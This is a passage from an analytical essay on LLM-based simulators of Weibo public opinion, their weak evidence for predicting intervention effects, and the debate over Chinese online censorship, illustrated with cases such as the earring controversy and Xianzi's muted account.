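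3. **Send in three kinds of agent.** Doubters question the information in front of susceptible users, refuters give influential spreaders sources that contradict it, and blockers issue notices restricting the accounts or content at its source.
4. **Adjust the mix.** The system scores how far the interventions spread and how much they changed opinions and emotions, then weighs this against their cost. It uses the results so far to choose the next mix of agents.

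The method assumes its operator already knows which information is false. If the county entered the accusation about the villa as false, the system would look for the most efficient way to stop people believing it, even if it was true. The application, which the university filed on 10 April 2026, describes interventions inside a simulator and doesn't show that anyone has used the method on real accounts.

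### Why a good replay is weak evidence

A simulator can match past posts closely and still be wrong about what an intervention would change. Suppose 72% of comments would be angry if a county government stayed silent and 68% if it apologised. A simulator that predicts 70% in both cases is off by only two points each time but misses the four-point drop from the apology.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this problem is common. They had three language models imitate the 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment that tested 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change. The language models matched individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models did, but their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the statistical models'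 error. Across countries, the correlation between error in matching individual answers and error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

Tuning a simulator to match past answers can make it worse at predicting effects. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that best reproduced individual answers, errors in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine comparisons. The models also exaggerated the link between attitudes and behaviour. The correlation between climate beliefs and action was 0.11 among real people, but 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulated answers. On Weibo, a simulator with the same fault might overestimate how many people who dislike an official statement will post about it.

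Li and Ji used small models that are now old, and their simulated people answered questions without talking to one another. Zheng and colleagues tested eight newer models on 30 classic social experiments in which the simulated participants did interact. Their net score was the share of effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. The best model scored 0.847 when they asked it what would happen, but 0.453 when it had to act out the experiment. It got the direction right in 66% of the simulated trials and reversed it in 21%.

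The models did worst on networks and communication, the group of experiments closest to a Weibo controversy. Their average score there was 0.011, so they reversed the effect almost as often as they got it right. They also did worse when more steps separated the intervention from the outcome. Doubling the number of simulated participants made no significant difference.

An official might therefore get a better answer by asking a language model whether to apologise than by running a simulation with 1,500 users. The comparison probably overstates how well asking directly works, since the models' training data may have included descriptions of these classic experiments. But a simulator's extra detail isn't worth much unless it gives better answers than this simpler method.

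Small choices by the developers can also decide the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described a player to GPT-5.2 in different formats, such as prose or a table, and the cooperation rate changed by up to 76 percentage points even though the meaning stayed the same. The same change moved another model's rate by only one point. Zheng and colleagues found that the best model's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on how they worded their general instructions.

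Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks for claims about policies and interventions. For POSIM, this would mean repeating the empathy experiment with several equivalent descriptions of empathy and several language models. The developers did test whether individual simulated users' decisions stayed stable when the feed was slightly changed or background information was reworded. POSIM scored 0.695 out of 1, the best of the four designs. But the grader was a language model whose instructions included a label for the type of design it was grading, which makes the result less convincing than scores from human graders who didn't know the label.

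This weakness is common in the field. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review of 35 studies, found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether a simulation was believable. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability. POSIM, IntervenSim and OpenSim do better because they compare their results with real records. Research is also growing faster than its standards. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for such simulations returned 4,200 results for 2026 by the end of March.

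### What deleted posts do to the data

Another problem is that Weibo's records show opinion after moderation. The papers on POSIM and OpenSim don't explain how the researchers dealt with posts that Weibo had deleted.

Missing posts can make an official statement look effective when it isn't. Suppose 60 of 100 comments about the villa are angry on the day before the county's statement. The statement changes nobody's mind, and 60 of the next day's 100 comments are also angry, but Weibo deletes 30 of the angry ones. Researchers who collect the data a week later find 30 angry comments out of 70, or 43%. A simulator trained on these records would learn that the statement reduced anger by 17 percentage points. If the county then relied on the simulator in a case where Weibo deleted nothing, it would expect a drop in anger that the statement wouldn't produce.

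The error can also go the other way. If Weibo deleted angry comments before the statement and deleted fewer of them afterwards, the statement would seem to have made people angrier. Researchers can't correct for either error without knowing what Weibo deleted and when.

Deletion also affects which users are simulated. POSIM kept only users with enough posts for a profile, and someone whose posts Weibo keeps deleting is less likely to qualify. The simulation may therefore leave out some of the people whose reactions officials most want to predict.

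Researchers could reduce the problem by checking for new posts every minute and noting which ones disappear, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2012. They would still miss posts that filters blocked on upload and anything people were afraid to write. Weibo probably has copies of many deleted posts, so it could build a more accurate simulator than outside researchers could.

### What the defenders can claim

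*SocioVerse2* (2026), which presents another simulator, argues for running copies of one simulation with different interventions, as POSIM does, because this allows a comparison that is impossible in reality. With enough repetitions, any consistent difference between the copies must come from the intervention. This is a real advantage, but it establishes cause and effect only among the simulated users. The studies by Li and Ji and by Zheng and colleagues tested whether real people would react the same way, with discouraging results.

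Other researchers accept the criticism and try to make the claims more precise. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) proposes separating two questions for simulations to answer. The first is whether an intervention was necessary. If the county stayed silent and people became furious, would they have been calmer had it spoken? The second is whether an intervention would be sufficient. If people are furious now, would a statement calm them? The answers can differ because early silence may cause anger that a later statement can't undo. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asks researchers to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated comments with what the same users wrote, which is a better test than asking whether the comments sound plausible.

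Simulated users also have a modest use that doesn't depend on the percentages. A press officer could show them a draft statement and read their replies. If several replies mention that the statement never explains who paid for the villa, she can check this by rereading the draft.

### A field test

To test whether a simulator can predict the effects of official replies, researchers would need to compare its predictions with the results of a randomised experiment on real controversies. A group of counties and companies could agree on two truthful, acceptable ways of answering complaints, such as a short acknowledgement and a detailed reply, and choose between them at random whenever a complaint on Weibo reached a certain size. They would exclude emergencies, since a delay or a vague reply could put people in danger.

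The researchers would publish the simulator's prediction before each reply appeared. They would save new comments every minute, so that later deletions couldn't distort the result, and have people rate a sample without knowing the prediction. They would also collect predictions from experienced press officers and an ordinary language model, and check whether anyone had solved the original problem.

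The number of controversies a field test would need depends on the size of the effect. As a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires 16 × (σ/δ)² cases for each reply, where σ is the typical variation between cases and δ is the difference. If the negative emotion ratio typically varied by 0.15 from one controversy to another, detecting a difference as large as POSIM's gap between silence and dialogue would require about 48 cases for each reply. The supposed empathy paradox would require about 310, and the gap between an early apology and dialogue about 14,400. The 0.15 is an assumption, but under it a field test could realistically check only the largest differences in POSIM's tables.

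No government agency is known to have acted on a simulated result from the studies described here. The papers on POSIM and OpenSim report no use by officials, by Weibo or by the organisations in their case studies. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an agency would have little reason to announce it, and ChinaFile's procurement notices end in 2020, before these simulators existed. The OpenSim paper warns that others could misuse such techniques for targeted persuasion or large-scale manipulation. An office that believed the predictions could do so without proof that they are accurate.

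## The dispute over legitimacy and censorship

A county official who trusted a simulator could use it to write a more honest answer to the villa accusation, or to find the quickest way to make people drop the subject. Whether either use is acceptable depends on an older dispute about who should control what people say on Weibo, and why. The Party's leaders defend their control as a service to the public and as a condition of staying in power. Critics object that nobody independent can check that control.

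### The state's case

Xi Jinping explained the Party's position to the Politburo, its two dozen or so top leaders, on 28 November 2025. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary the next day, *Xi stresses improving long-term mechanisms for cyberspace governance* (2025). The full speech came out a year later, in the 1 December 2026 issue of the Party journal *Qiushi*. *Xi Jinping on China's internet governance* (Jia and Liu, 2026) provides an English translation.

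Xi appeals to public complaints, saying that people still object to much of what they find online and that the state should respond. The Chinese text in *Qiushi* lists disorderly live streams, fan clubs, abuse, rumours and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Xi wants earlier warnings of abuse, better tracing of false content and clear requirements for labelling AI-made material.

These harms are real, and some have nothing to do with politics. In Songshan, a district in Inner Mongolia, users posted that anyone could pick cabbages for free from certain fields. The five growers were selling the crop and had already earned 461,000 yuan from it. The posts led to substantial losses for farmers, according to the district's investigation report, and a correction a week later would not have recovered the crop.

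Xi is equally open about politics. He says the Party can't hope to govern for long if it fails to master the internet, and his first lesson from past experience is that the Party must lead internet governance. He wants officials to guide public opinion and channel users' emotions. He also wants them to use technology to stop harmful information from spreading and to keep online incitement from moving offline. CSET's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*, a translation of the 2025 summary with a short commentary, concludes that Xi sees AI more as a help to the Party's control than as a threat to it.

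Protecting the public and protecting the Party are compatible aims when the problem is a false story about cabbages, but they can conflict when someone accuses an official, because the Party may have an interest in hiding something the public wants to know. In his speech, Xi doesn't say which aim should come first in such a case.

Some scholars defend the system with a more modest argument, which doesn't depend on trusting the Party. A government without competitive elections has trouble finding out what people are angry about, and its local officials have reasons to hide bad news. *The Ambivalent Governance of Platformed Chinese Feminism Under Censorship* (Gu and Heemsbergen, 2023) reviews research on this view, which holds that the authorities leave many complaints visible to track discontent and check on local government, but suppress those that might lead to collective action. Mei and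 Wu's study of vaccine purchases is good evidence that online anger can change what local governments do.

In January 2022 a video spread showing a woman in Feng county, Jiangsu province, who had given birth to eight children. The county at first denied that anyone had trafficked her. The province then sent investigators, who interviewed more than 4,600 people and examined about 1,000 files, according to the official report printed in Xinmin Evening News (2022). DNA tests linked the woman to a family in Yunnan, and the province concluded that traffickers had sold her.

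Officials sometimes answer smaller suspicions too. Zou (2025), in *Mercedes SUV driver exposed for misusing husband's work certificate*, describes an inquiry into a woman who had used her husband's law enforcement certificate to intimidate someone. Users had also asked how she could afford a Mercedes. Investigators replied that she had bought it used for 178,000 yuan, 78,000 of it borrowed.

News outlets can add to the pressure. In December 2025 the Chinese magazine Caixin published a commentary calling on the authorities in Chengdu to respond to online allegations that a graduate named Xu Xinrui had been forced into a psychiatric hospital for reporting a community official. The authorities published their findings about 12 hours later, according to Caixin's *In Chengdu, Official Silence Only Fuels Public Doubt* (2025). The case shows that a Chinese magazine could publicly criticise a local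 government's silence and see it end the same day. The timing doesn't prove that the commentary caused the release, because a joint investigation must have begun earlier.

All these complaints had become too well known to ignore. They show that the system can respond, but not how often it does, because outsiders cannot count the complaints that Weibo removed before they attracted attention.

### The critics' case

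Critics usually start from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on free expression. It allows governments to restrict speech, but only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, said in 2011 that such a law must be public and precise enough for people to know what they may say. Restrictions must also be proportionate, so governments should use the least intrusive measure that works.

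Suppose the woman's photograph of the villa shows the home address of the official's children. Covering the address would protect them, and it would pass this test if a published rule required it. Deleting the whole accusation would probably fail, because covering the address would be enough to protect the children. Deleting it under a secret instruction would fail even if the accusation later turned out to be false, because she could not have known about the rule.

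China signed the treaty in 1998 but hasn't ratified it, so the state can reply that the treaty's full obligations don't bind it. It can also point out that the treaty allows limits on speech for public order and national security. But Article 35 of China's own constitution promises freedom of speech, and Article 41 gives citizens the right to criticise any state body or official, so critics can make much of their argument from Chinese law.

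They also object that no independent body can settle disputes over removals. A user who loses a post can complain to Weibo, but Weibo answers to the CAC. Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership, and if the order behind a removal is secret, the user has little evidence to show a judge. The press can sometimes help, as Caixin did in Chengdu, but news outlets need state licences and receive instructions from the Party's propaganda authorities. The vague legal categories make this worse, because a moderator can nearly always find one that fits.

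*Information Control and Communist Party Legitimacy in China* (Gardner, 2024) analyses leaked secret instructions that the authorities sent to media organisations between 2013 and 2018, along with political posts from the *People's Daily* Weibo account. Gardner found that they covered a much wider range of political subjects than collective action, which King, Pan and Roberts had identified as the censors' main target in 2011. The authorities promoted nationalism and moral values while limiting discussion of the Party itself and of problems such as pollution and disasters. Gardner describes an "anaesthetised information environment", in which people feel patriotic but politics seems as unpolitical as possible.

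The leaked instructions aren't a random sample. They also governed what news organisations published, whereas King and colleagues measured what websites deleted, so both findings could be right. A website might leave up an angry post about a hospital while newspapers follow an order not to investigate, so readers would see the complaint but might never learn whether it was true.

Critics can also cite recent cases in which the authorities suppressed a grievance. In August 2025, videos spread of three teenagers beating a girl in the Sichuan city of Jiangyou, and thousands of residents protested to demand accountability. CSIS's *Bullying Triggers Protests and Crackdown in China*, an analysis by a Washington research institute, presents the response as evidence that the government still prefers suppressing dissent to dealing with its causes. The case fits Xi's demand to stop online incitement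 from moving offline. It also shows a drawback of that demand, since residents protested because they thought the authorities had failed to deal with the beating.

### Whether the public agrees

The Party says it governs the internet in response to what people want. If most people freely supported its methods, critics would have to explain why their own standard should prevail. Surveys do find support for internet control. *Most Chinese Say They Approve of Government Internet Control* (2008), by Deborah Fallows of the Pew Internet Project, reports a 2007 survey of seven Chinese cities in which more than 80% of respondents thought someone should manage or control the internet. Almost 85% thought the government should do it. But while nearly nine in ten wanted controls on pornography, only about four in ten wanted them on politics.

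That survey is older than Weibo. Yang's more recent experiment found that encouraging people to report posts made them more supportive of state censorship. But the comments that King, Pan and Roberts compared suggest that Weibo users are much more sceptical of opinion guidance than readers of the nationalist *Global Times*.

People may also be afraid to answer surveys about the Chinese state honestly. Researchers can reduce this risk with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Party". They ask only how many statements each person agrees with, so respondents usually don't have to reveal their answer to the sensitive one. If the two groups average 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

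Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. The researchers consider even this an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list either. Their questions were about the Party, not moderation, and someone who dislikes the Party might still want Weibo to remove scams. But people who hide opposition to the Party would probably hide opposition to its censorship too.

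Fear of answering honestly is less of a problem for an experiment like Yang's. If both groups exaggerate their support by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when the researcher compares them. It wouldn't cancel out if encouraging people to report posts also made them more careful about what they told the researcher.

Even honest support may depend on what people have been able to read. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). From 2015 to 2017 they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them a free tool for getting past the blocks on foreign websites. Nearly half of these students never used the tool, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers then encouraged some students to read foreign news by rewarding correct answers in quizzes about it. These students kept reading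 after the rewards stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about China's economy and expressed more willingness to act on their views. They passed on only a little of what they had learned to their roommates.

Each side can use this experiment. The state can point out that most students showed little interest in what it had blocked, so the controls weren't denying them something they wanted. Critics can answer that the students changed their minds after reading the blocked material, so some of their earlier support had depended on not knowing what it contained. The second point is more damaging to a claim of consent, because people can't meaningfully agree to have information removed if they don't know what it is. The students were an educated minority, though, and the experiment is nearly ten years old.

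Censorship can backfire when people notice it. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's block on Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. Millions of users got tools to avoid the block. Many of them then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had already blocked, and began reading about political subjects that had not interested them before. In *Censored* (2018), Roberts compared pairs of Weibo users who had written nearly identical posts, only one of which the platform had removed. Users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship.

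Censorship doesn't always provoke a backlash. In *Normalization of Censorship*, a study from the early 2020s, Tony Zirui Yang found that many of the articles censors removed from WeChat had nothing to do with politics. In a survey experiment, people who saw that censors also removed harmless material reacted less negatively than people who saw only political removals. Users who are used to losing posts about celebrities and diets may object less to losing one about a land bureau. A broad campaign against online disorder could therefore make political censorship easier to accept, even if nobody intended it to.

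### A discussion that continued after Weibo muted its host

Censorship can also fail to end a conversation. Gu and Heemsbergen studied the Weibo account of Zhou Xiaoxuan, known as Xianzi, who had sued Zhu Jun, a prominent presenter at the state broadcaster CCTV, for sexual harassment. Her case became one of the best known in China's #MeToo movement. On 20 May 2021 Weibo banned her account from posting for 15 days, and later extended the ban to a year. It also reportedly muted other accounts that supported her or simply discussed the lawsuit.

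Gu and Heemsbergen collected the comments directly under Xianzi's posts from May 2018 to 12 September 2021, two days before a court ruled that she hadn't proved her case. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they had 89,597 comments. Their software grouped these into 38 topics, which the researchers then read and combined into six clusters and three broader themes. After Xianzi could no longer publish anything new, people kept using her old posts to discuss other women's experiences and wider social problems.

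Gu and Heemsbergen interpreted the emojis by hand because their software had removed them before sorting the comments. They found that some users conveyed sensitive points through emojis that this software could not interpret and a censor's software might also miss. They call Weibo's approach "ambivalent governance" because the platform muted Xianzi but left up much of the discussion around her. Commercial interest may partly explain this.

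The study is good evidence that muting an account doesn't necessarily silence its readers. It doesn't show that feminists could speak freely, because it includes only comments that were still online in September 2021. The data leaves out comments Weibo had already deleted and people who decided not to comment after seeing Xianzi muted. Xianzi also lost the ability to tell her own followers what was happening in court, which the surviving comments couldn't replace.

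### The earring controversy

The 2025 dispute over an actress's earrings is a good test of whether an official response can replace free criticism. On 11 May, Huang Yang Tiantian, then 17, posted a selfie in earrings she said she had borrowed from her mother. Users identified them as emerald earrings from the British jeweller Graff, estimated to cost 2.3 million yuan (about $320,000), according to Sinica Podcast's *There is no 300 taels of silver buried here*. The picture put her at the top of trending lists.

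Users then found that her father had been a civil servant in Ya'an, a city in Sichuan, and asked how the family could afford such jewellery. Some suspected that he had profited from rebuilding after an earthquake. Zhang (2025), in *Earring Gate*, credits these users with prompting officials to investigate.

A joint team of Party disciplinary officials, police and market regulators published its first findings on 22 May. Wei (2025), in *Actress Huangyang's father under investigation*, reports that the father joined the civil service in 2011, worked in urban management and then investment promotion, and resigned in 2017. The team found that he had played no part in reconstruction projects, but that he had run a business without permission while an official and had concealed a breach of the family planning rules of the time.

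The final result came on 16 July. The earrings were glass imitations that a friend had given to the actress's mother in 2016. Investigators found no record that anyone had bought the real ones from the brand's shops in China, and no evidence that the father had profited from reconstruction or charity funds. They confiscated 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) that he had illegally earned from a company. *Mystery of actress's ear rings resolved* (Wang, 2025) reports that the father faced no further penalty because he had already left government and the penalties for the family planning breach no longer existed.

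The crowd was wrong about the earrings and, as far as the inquiry could establish, about the earthquake money, but it was right that something in the father's record deserved investigation. A rule that allowed people to publish only what they could prove would have prevented the false accusations, and probably the inquiry too.

The state can fairly claim that its officials took the question seriously, published details and cleared the family of the worst suspicion. It can also point to the harm done to a teenager. The published findings list nothing that she had done wrong, yet users speculated that the producers of her television drama would digitally replace her face. The drama came out with her still in it. Layar Hijau's *Huang Yang Tiantian Apologizes Over Earring Controversy, Vows to Improve Herself* (2026) reports that she was still apologising almost a year later.

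Critics can accept every finding and still object that officials investigated a former official and that no independent newspaper or court checked their work. Many users didn't believe the officials. The Chinese columnist Yan Zhihua wrote about the affair two days after the first findings, and the magazine's digest of the column compares the mood to the "Tacitus trap", in which people distrust a government whatever it does. In the digest of *Female Actress’s “Wearing Million-Yuan Earrings” Incident Escalates*, Yan (2025) asks for quick, thorough and transparent investigations and better guidance of public opinion, and prefers sceptical users to apathetic ones.

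This distrust is a practical problem for the state as well as a moral one. When officials clear someone, people have more reason to believe the finding if others were free to dispute it. Free criticism can therefore help an innocent official in a way that an internal inquiry can't. If Weibo had deleted every post that challenged the findings on the earrings, the family would have had a harder time proving that the inquiry was honest.

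Evidence from a larger crisis also suggests that officials can be active online without addressing people's concerns. *Digital Public Opinion in China* (Yu and Zhang, 2026) sorted 68,698 Weibo posts from the 2022 Shanghai lockdown into four themes: life, supplies, the pandemic and governance. Governance was the most prominent theme and attracted negative feeling, while posts about the pandemic itself were often positive because people were helping one another. Yu and Zhang found that discussion of governance was disconnected from people's concerns about daily life and getting supplies.

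### Who decides what is harmful

By contrast, the cyber police punished two people for harassing a village official online over her "gold" earrings. According to City News Service's *2 punished for online harassment of village official over gold earrings*, the official, Xiang, had appeared in the media during flood relief work. Some users asked how an "ordinary rural woman could afford gold earrings", and one joked that they must weigh 100 grams. Xiang said she had bought them online for a few dozen yuan.

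In both cases, users saw jewellery that turned out to be cheap, guessed that it was expensive and wondered where the money had come from. The Ya'an authorities investigated the family, while the police in Xiang's case penalised the users. Users had a better reason to ask about the actress, whose jewellery was reportedly priced at 2.3 million yuan, and some of the comments about Xiang, who was handing out emergency supplies at the time, were insults. But someone who sees an official in expensive-looking earrings still can't easily tell from these cases whether asking about them will lead to an inquiry or to a police penalty for asking.

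The definition of harm can also include accurate reports that make people gloomy. In 2023 the video blogger Hu Chenfeng met a 78-year-old woman whose only regular income was a pension of 107 yuan a month, about $15. He took her to a supermarket and showed that the money bought some rice, flour, eggs and a few pork chops. Platforms removed the video within hours and acted against his accounts, according to Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom*. The video embarrassed a government that had declared victory over absolute poverty. It's hard to see whom it harmed, and if Hu had chosen an unusual case, the government could have responded with figures for other pensioners.

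Xi says in his speech that the standards for telling good content from bad must be clear and recognisable. He probably means that moderators should be firmer, but critics could also use this sentence, because clear standards would protect users too. A platform would have to say which standard the pension video had broken.

Most countries let the state define some kinds of harmful speech, and most platforms add further rules. The Chinese system differs because the Party can define criticism of itself as harmful and then decide whether that definition was fair. A court that could rule against the Party would remove this conflict of interest, but it would also contradict Xi's first principle, that the Party must lead. Better-written rules therefore can't settle this part of the dispute.

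### Treating anger as the problem

Automation makes these old questions more urgent because it makes control cheaper and its effects easier to predict. But simulation could also improve how officials behave. In the simulated tests on Xibei, Xi'an and Guilin, openness generally worked better than silence or defensiveness. An official who believed these results might publish the land bureau chief's property records instead of asking Weibo to delete the photograph. That would be better for users than the usual deletion, and officials might accept the advice more readily from a program than from a critic.

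The program recommends honesty only when honesty calms people. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a county simulates three responses to the villa accusation. If it publishes proof that the bureau chief took bribes, people are disgusted and the negative emotion ratio rises to 0.80. If it says nothing, the ratio is 0.75. If it limits how far the story travels, fewer people hear of it and the ratio falls to 0.60. POSIM lets an operator restrict the reach of content, and its measure would rank that option first, even though it tells people the least.

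POSIM's replay of the earring case raises the same problem. The simulated period ran from 8 a.m. on 16 May 2025 to 6 a.m. on 18 May, four days before investigators published anything. The public was asking a question that no authority had yet answered. When Zhang and colleagues edited their simulated users to make them more rational or better at managing their emotions, they counted the drop in negative emotion as an improvement. Some of that drop might have been good, since a careful person would have waited to learn whether the earrings were real. But the simulation couldn't show what a calmer public might have lost. Public pressure helped bring about the real inquiry, whereas POSIM takes outside events from a fixed schedule, so its users' anger couldn't affect whether an inquiry happened.

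The developers' list of psychological types also tends to treat suspicion as a flaw. Alongside venting, following the crowd and self-expression, it includes "anti-authority resentment" and "curiosity-seeking". A curiosity-seeker believes that "there must be undisclosed details behind this event", which was true in the earring case. The model can also give users a desire for justice as a motive, so it doesn't reduce every complaint to a personality problem. But an official reading its output could easily mistake a well-founded suspicion for a trait to manage.

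Zhang and colleagues state that they hold no opinions or positions on the events they studied, but their tables mark a lower share of negative emotion as better and print the lowest figures in bold. Preferring less negative emotion is itself a position, though a common one in research on crisis communication. It is much more appropriate for a restaurant that wants to keep its customers than for a government that citizens are trying to hold to account. It also fits Xi's instruction to channel users' emotions.

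A fairer test would measure whether the response dealt with the complaint. In the villa case, a county could check whether readers learned who owned the house, whether the statement was true, and whether anyone had removed accurate posts. People might end up angrier and better informed, and that would count as a success. Defenders of POSIM could reasonably reply that its design allows other measures and that officials also have to prevent abuse and panic. They would then need to distinguish anger at a threat to someone's safety from anger at a bribe, which a single ratio can't do.

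### The people inside the simulation

To copy real accounts, POSIM's developers collected people's posts, names, genders, regions, follower counts and personal descriptions. A language model then wrote a first-person description of each selected user and matched them to a psychological profile. The developers ran all of this through SiliconFlow, a commercial AI service. Their ethical statement says the research relies entirely on publicly available data, and it doesn't mention asking anyone for consent.

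Commenting on Weibo does not imply consent to being simulated. A program might classify a woman who wrote three angry posts about earrings as resentful of authority and test what would calm her down. The profile might be wrong, and she couldn't correct it because she would never know it existed.

Researchers sympathetic to Weibo's critics also use posts without asking the people who wrote them. Under Australian rules, Gu and Heemsbergen didn't need an ethics committee's approval to study public comments, and they didn't seek it. They removed identifying details. But they grouped comments by subject and didn't predict how particular people would react to an intervention. The risk to an individual comes mainly from such predictions, especially if a police force or local government has them.

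China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, offers some protection. It lets organisations process information that people have already made public, within reasonable limits, unless the person refuses. This right to refuse is of little use to people who don't know they have been profiled. Organisations also need consent if the processing would have a major effect on someone's rights. Replaying an old controversy for research may have no such effect, but using the same profiles to decide whose posts to limit during a new one plainly could.

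The developers say POSIM is exclusively for academic research, but this doesn't stop others from using the published code for other purposes. A ministry could use the program to help write a clearer flood warning or to help bury a complaint about the flood defences. This dual-use problem is harder to dismiss because the developers have a military employer. ASPI's *How China’s military–civil fusion policy ties into its push for world-class universities*, an Australian commentary, says their university is known to carry out offensive cyber operations. Neither this nor the defence grant proves misuse, but together they make a one-sentence promise of academic use a weak safeguard.

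Secrecy makes persuasion harder for readers to discount. They expect a county government's statement to favor its own side and can allow for that, but they can't allow for the county having secretly tried 50 versions on simulated copies of them and published the one that stopped the most questions. Companies test advertisements in a similar way, but residents can't switch land bureaus as easily as customers can switch shops.

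### Safeguards that might be acceptable

The two sides could agree on more safeguards than their principles suggest. Xi's call for clear standards and governing according to law would support publishing the reason for each removal. The CAC's draft law on online abuse already proposes that platforms explain account restrictions and review appeals. Even a government that cared only about its own stability would benefit from knowing when county officials had silenced an accurate complaint. The table shows what the state could plausibly accept without giving up Party leadership, and what critics would still ask for.

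| Issue | What the state could accept | What critics would still want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Clearer categories with published examples | An end to secret instructions and to bans on criticism of the Party |
| Removals | A stated reason and an appeal to the platform | An appeal to a court or body independent of the Party |
| Accusations against officials | Review by a higher level of government, never by the accused office | Freedom for journalists to investigate and publish |
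| Evidence | A confidential record of deleted posts for higher authorities | Access for independent researchers, with users' identities removed |
| Profiles in simulations | Anonymous groups in place of copies of real accounts | Notice to users and an effective right to refuse |
| Use of simulations | Tests of truthful statements, with a record of each test | Publication of the tests and a ban on testing ways to hide lawful criticism |

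Some of these measures would burden the authorities very little. Barring an office from handling accusations against itself would have stopped the county from reporting the villa post through its own staff. Simulating groups instead of individuals is also technically possible, since IntervenSim already represents whole crowds. This would lose some detail, but an official doesn't need a model of a particular teacher's temper to find out whether a statement is clear.

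Critics might accept automated moderation of scams, threats and private addresses under these conditions, if people could challenge mistakes. They might also accept a press office testing a truthful statement on simulated readers. They wouldn't accept using the same tools to reduce criticism of officials, however accurate the tools became, because a more accurate simulator would only make justified complaints easier to suppress. The Party could allow appeals against Weibo and against a county government, but it has shown no sign of allowing an appeal against itself.
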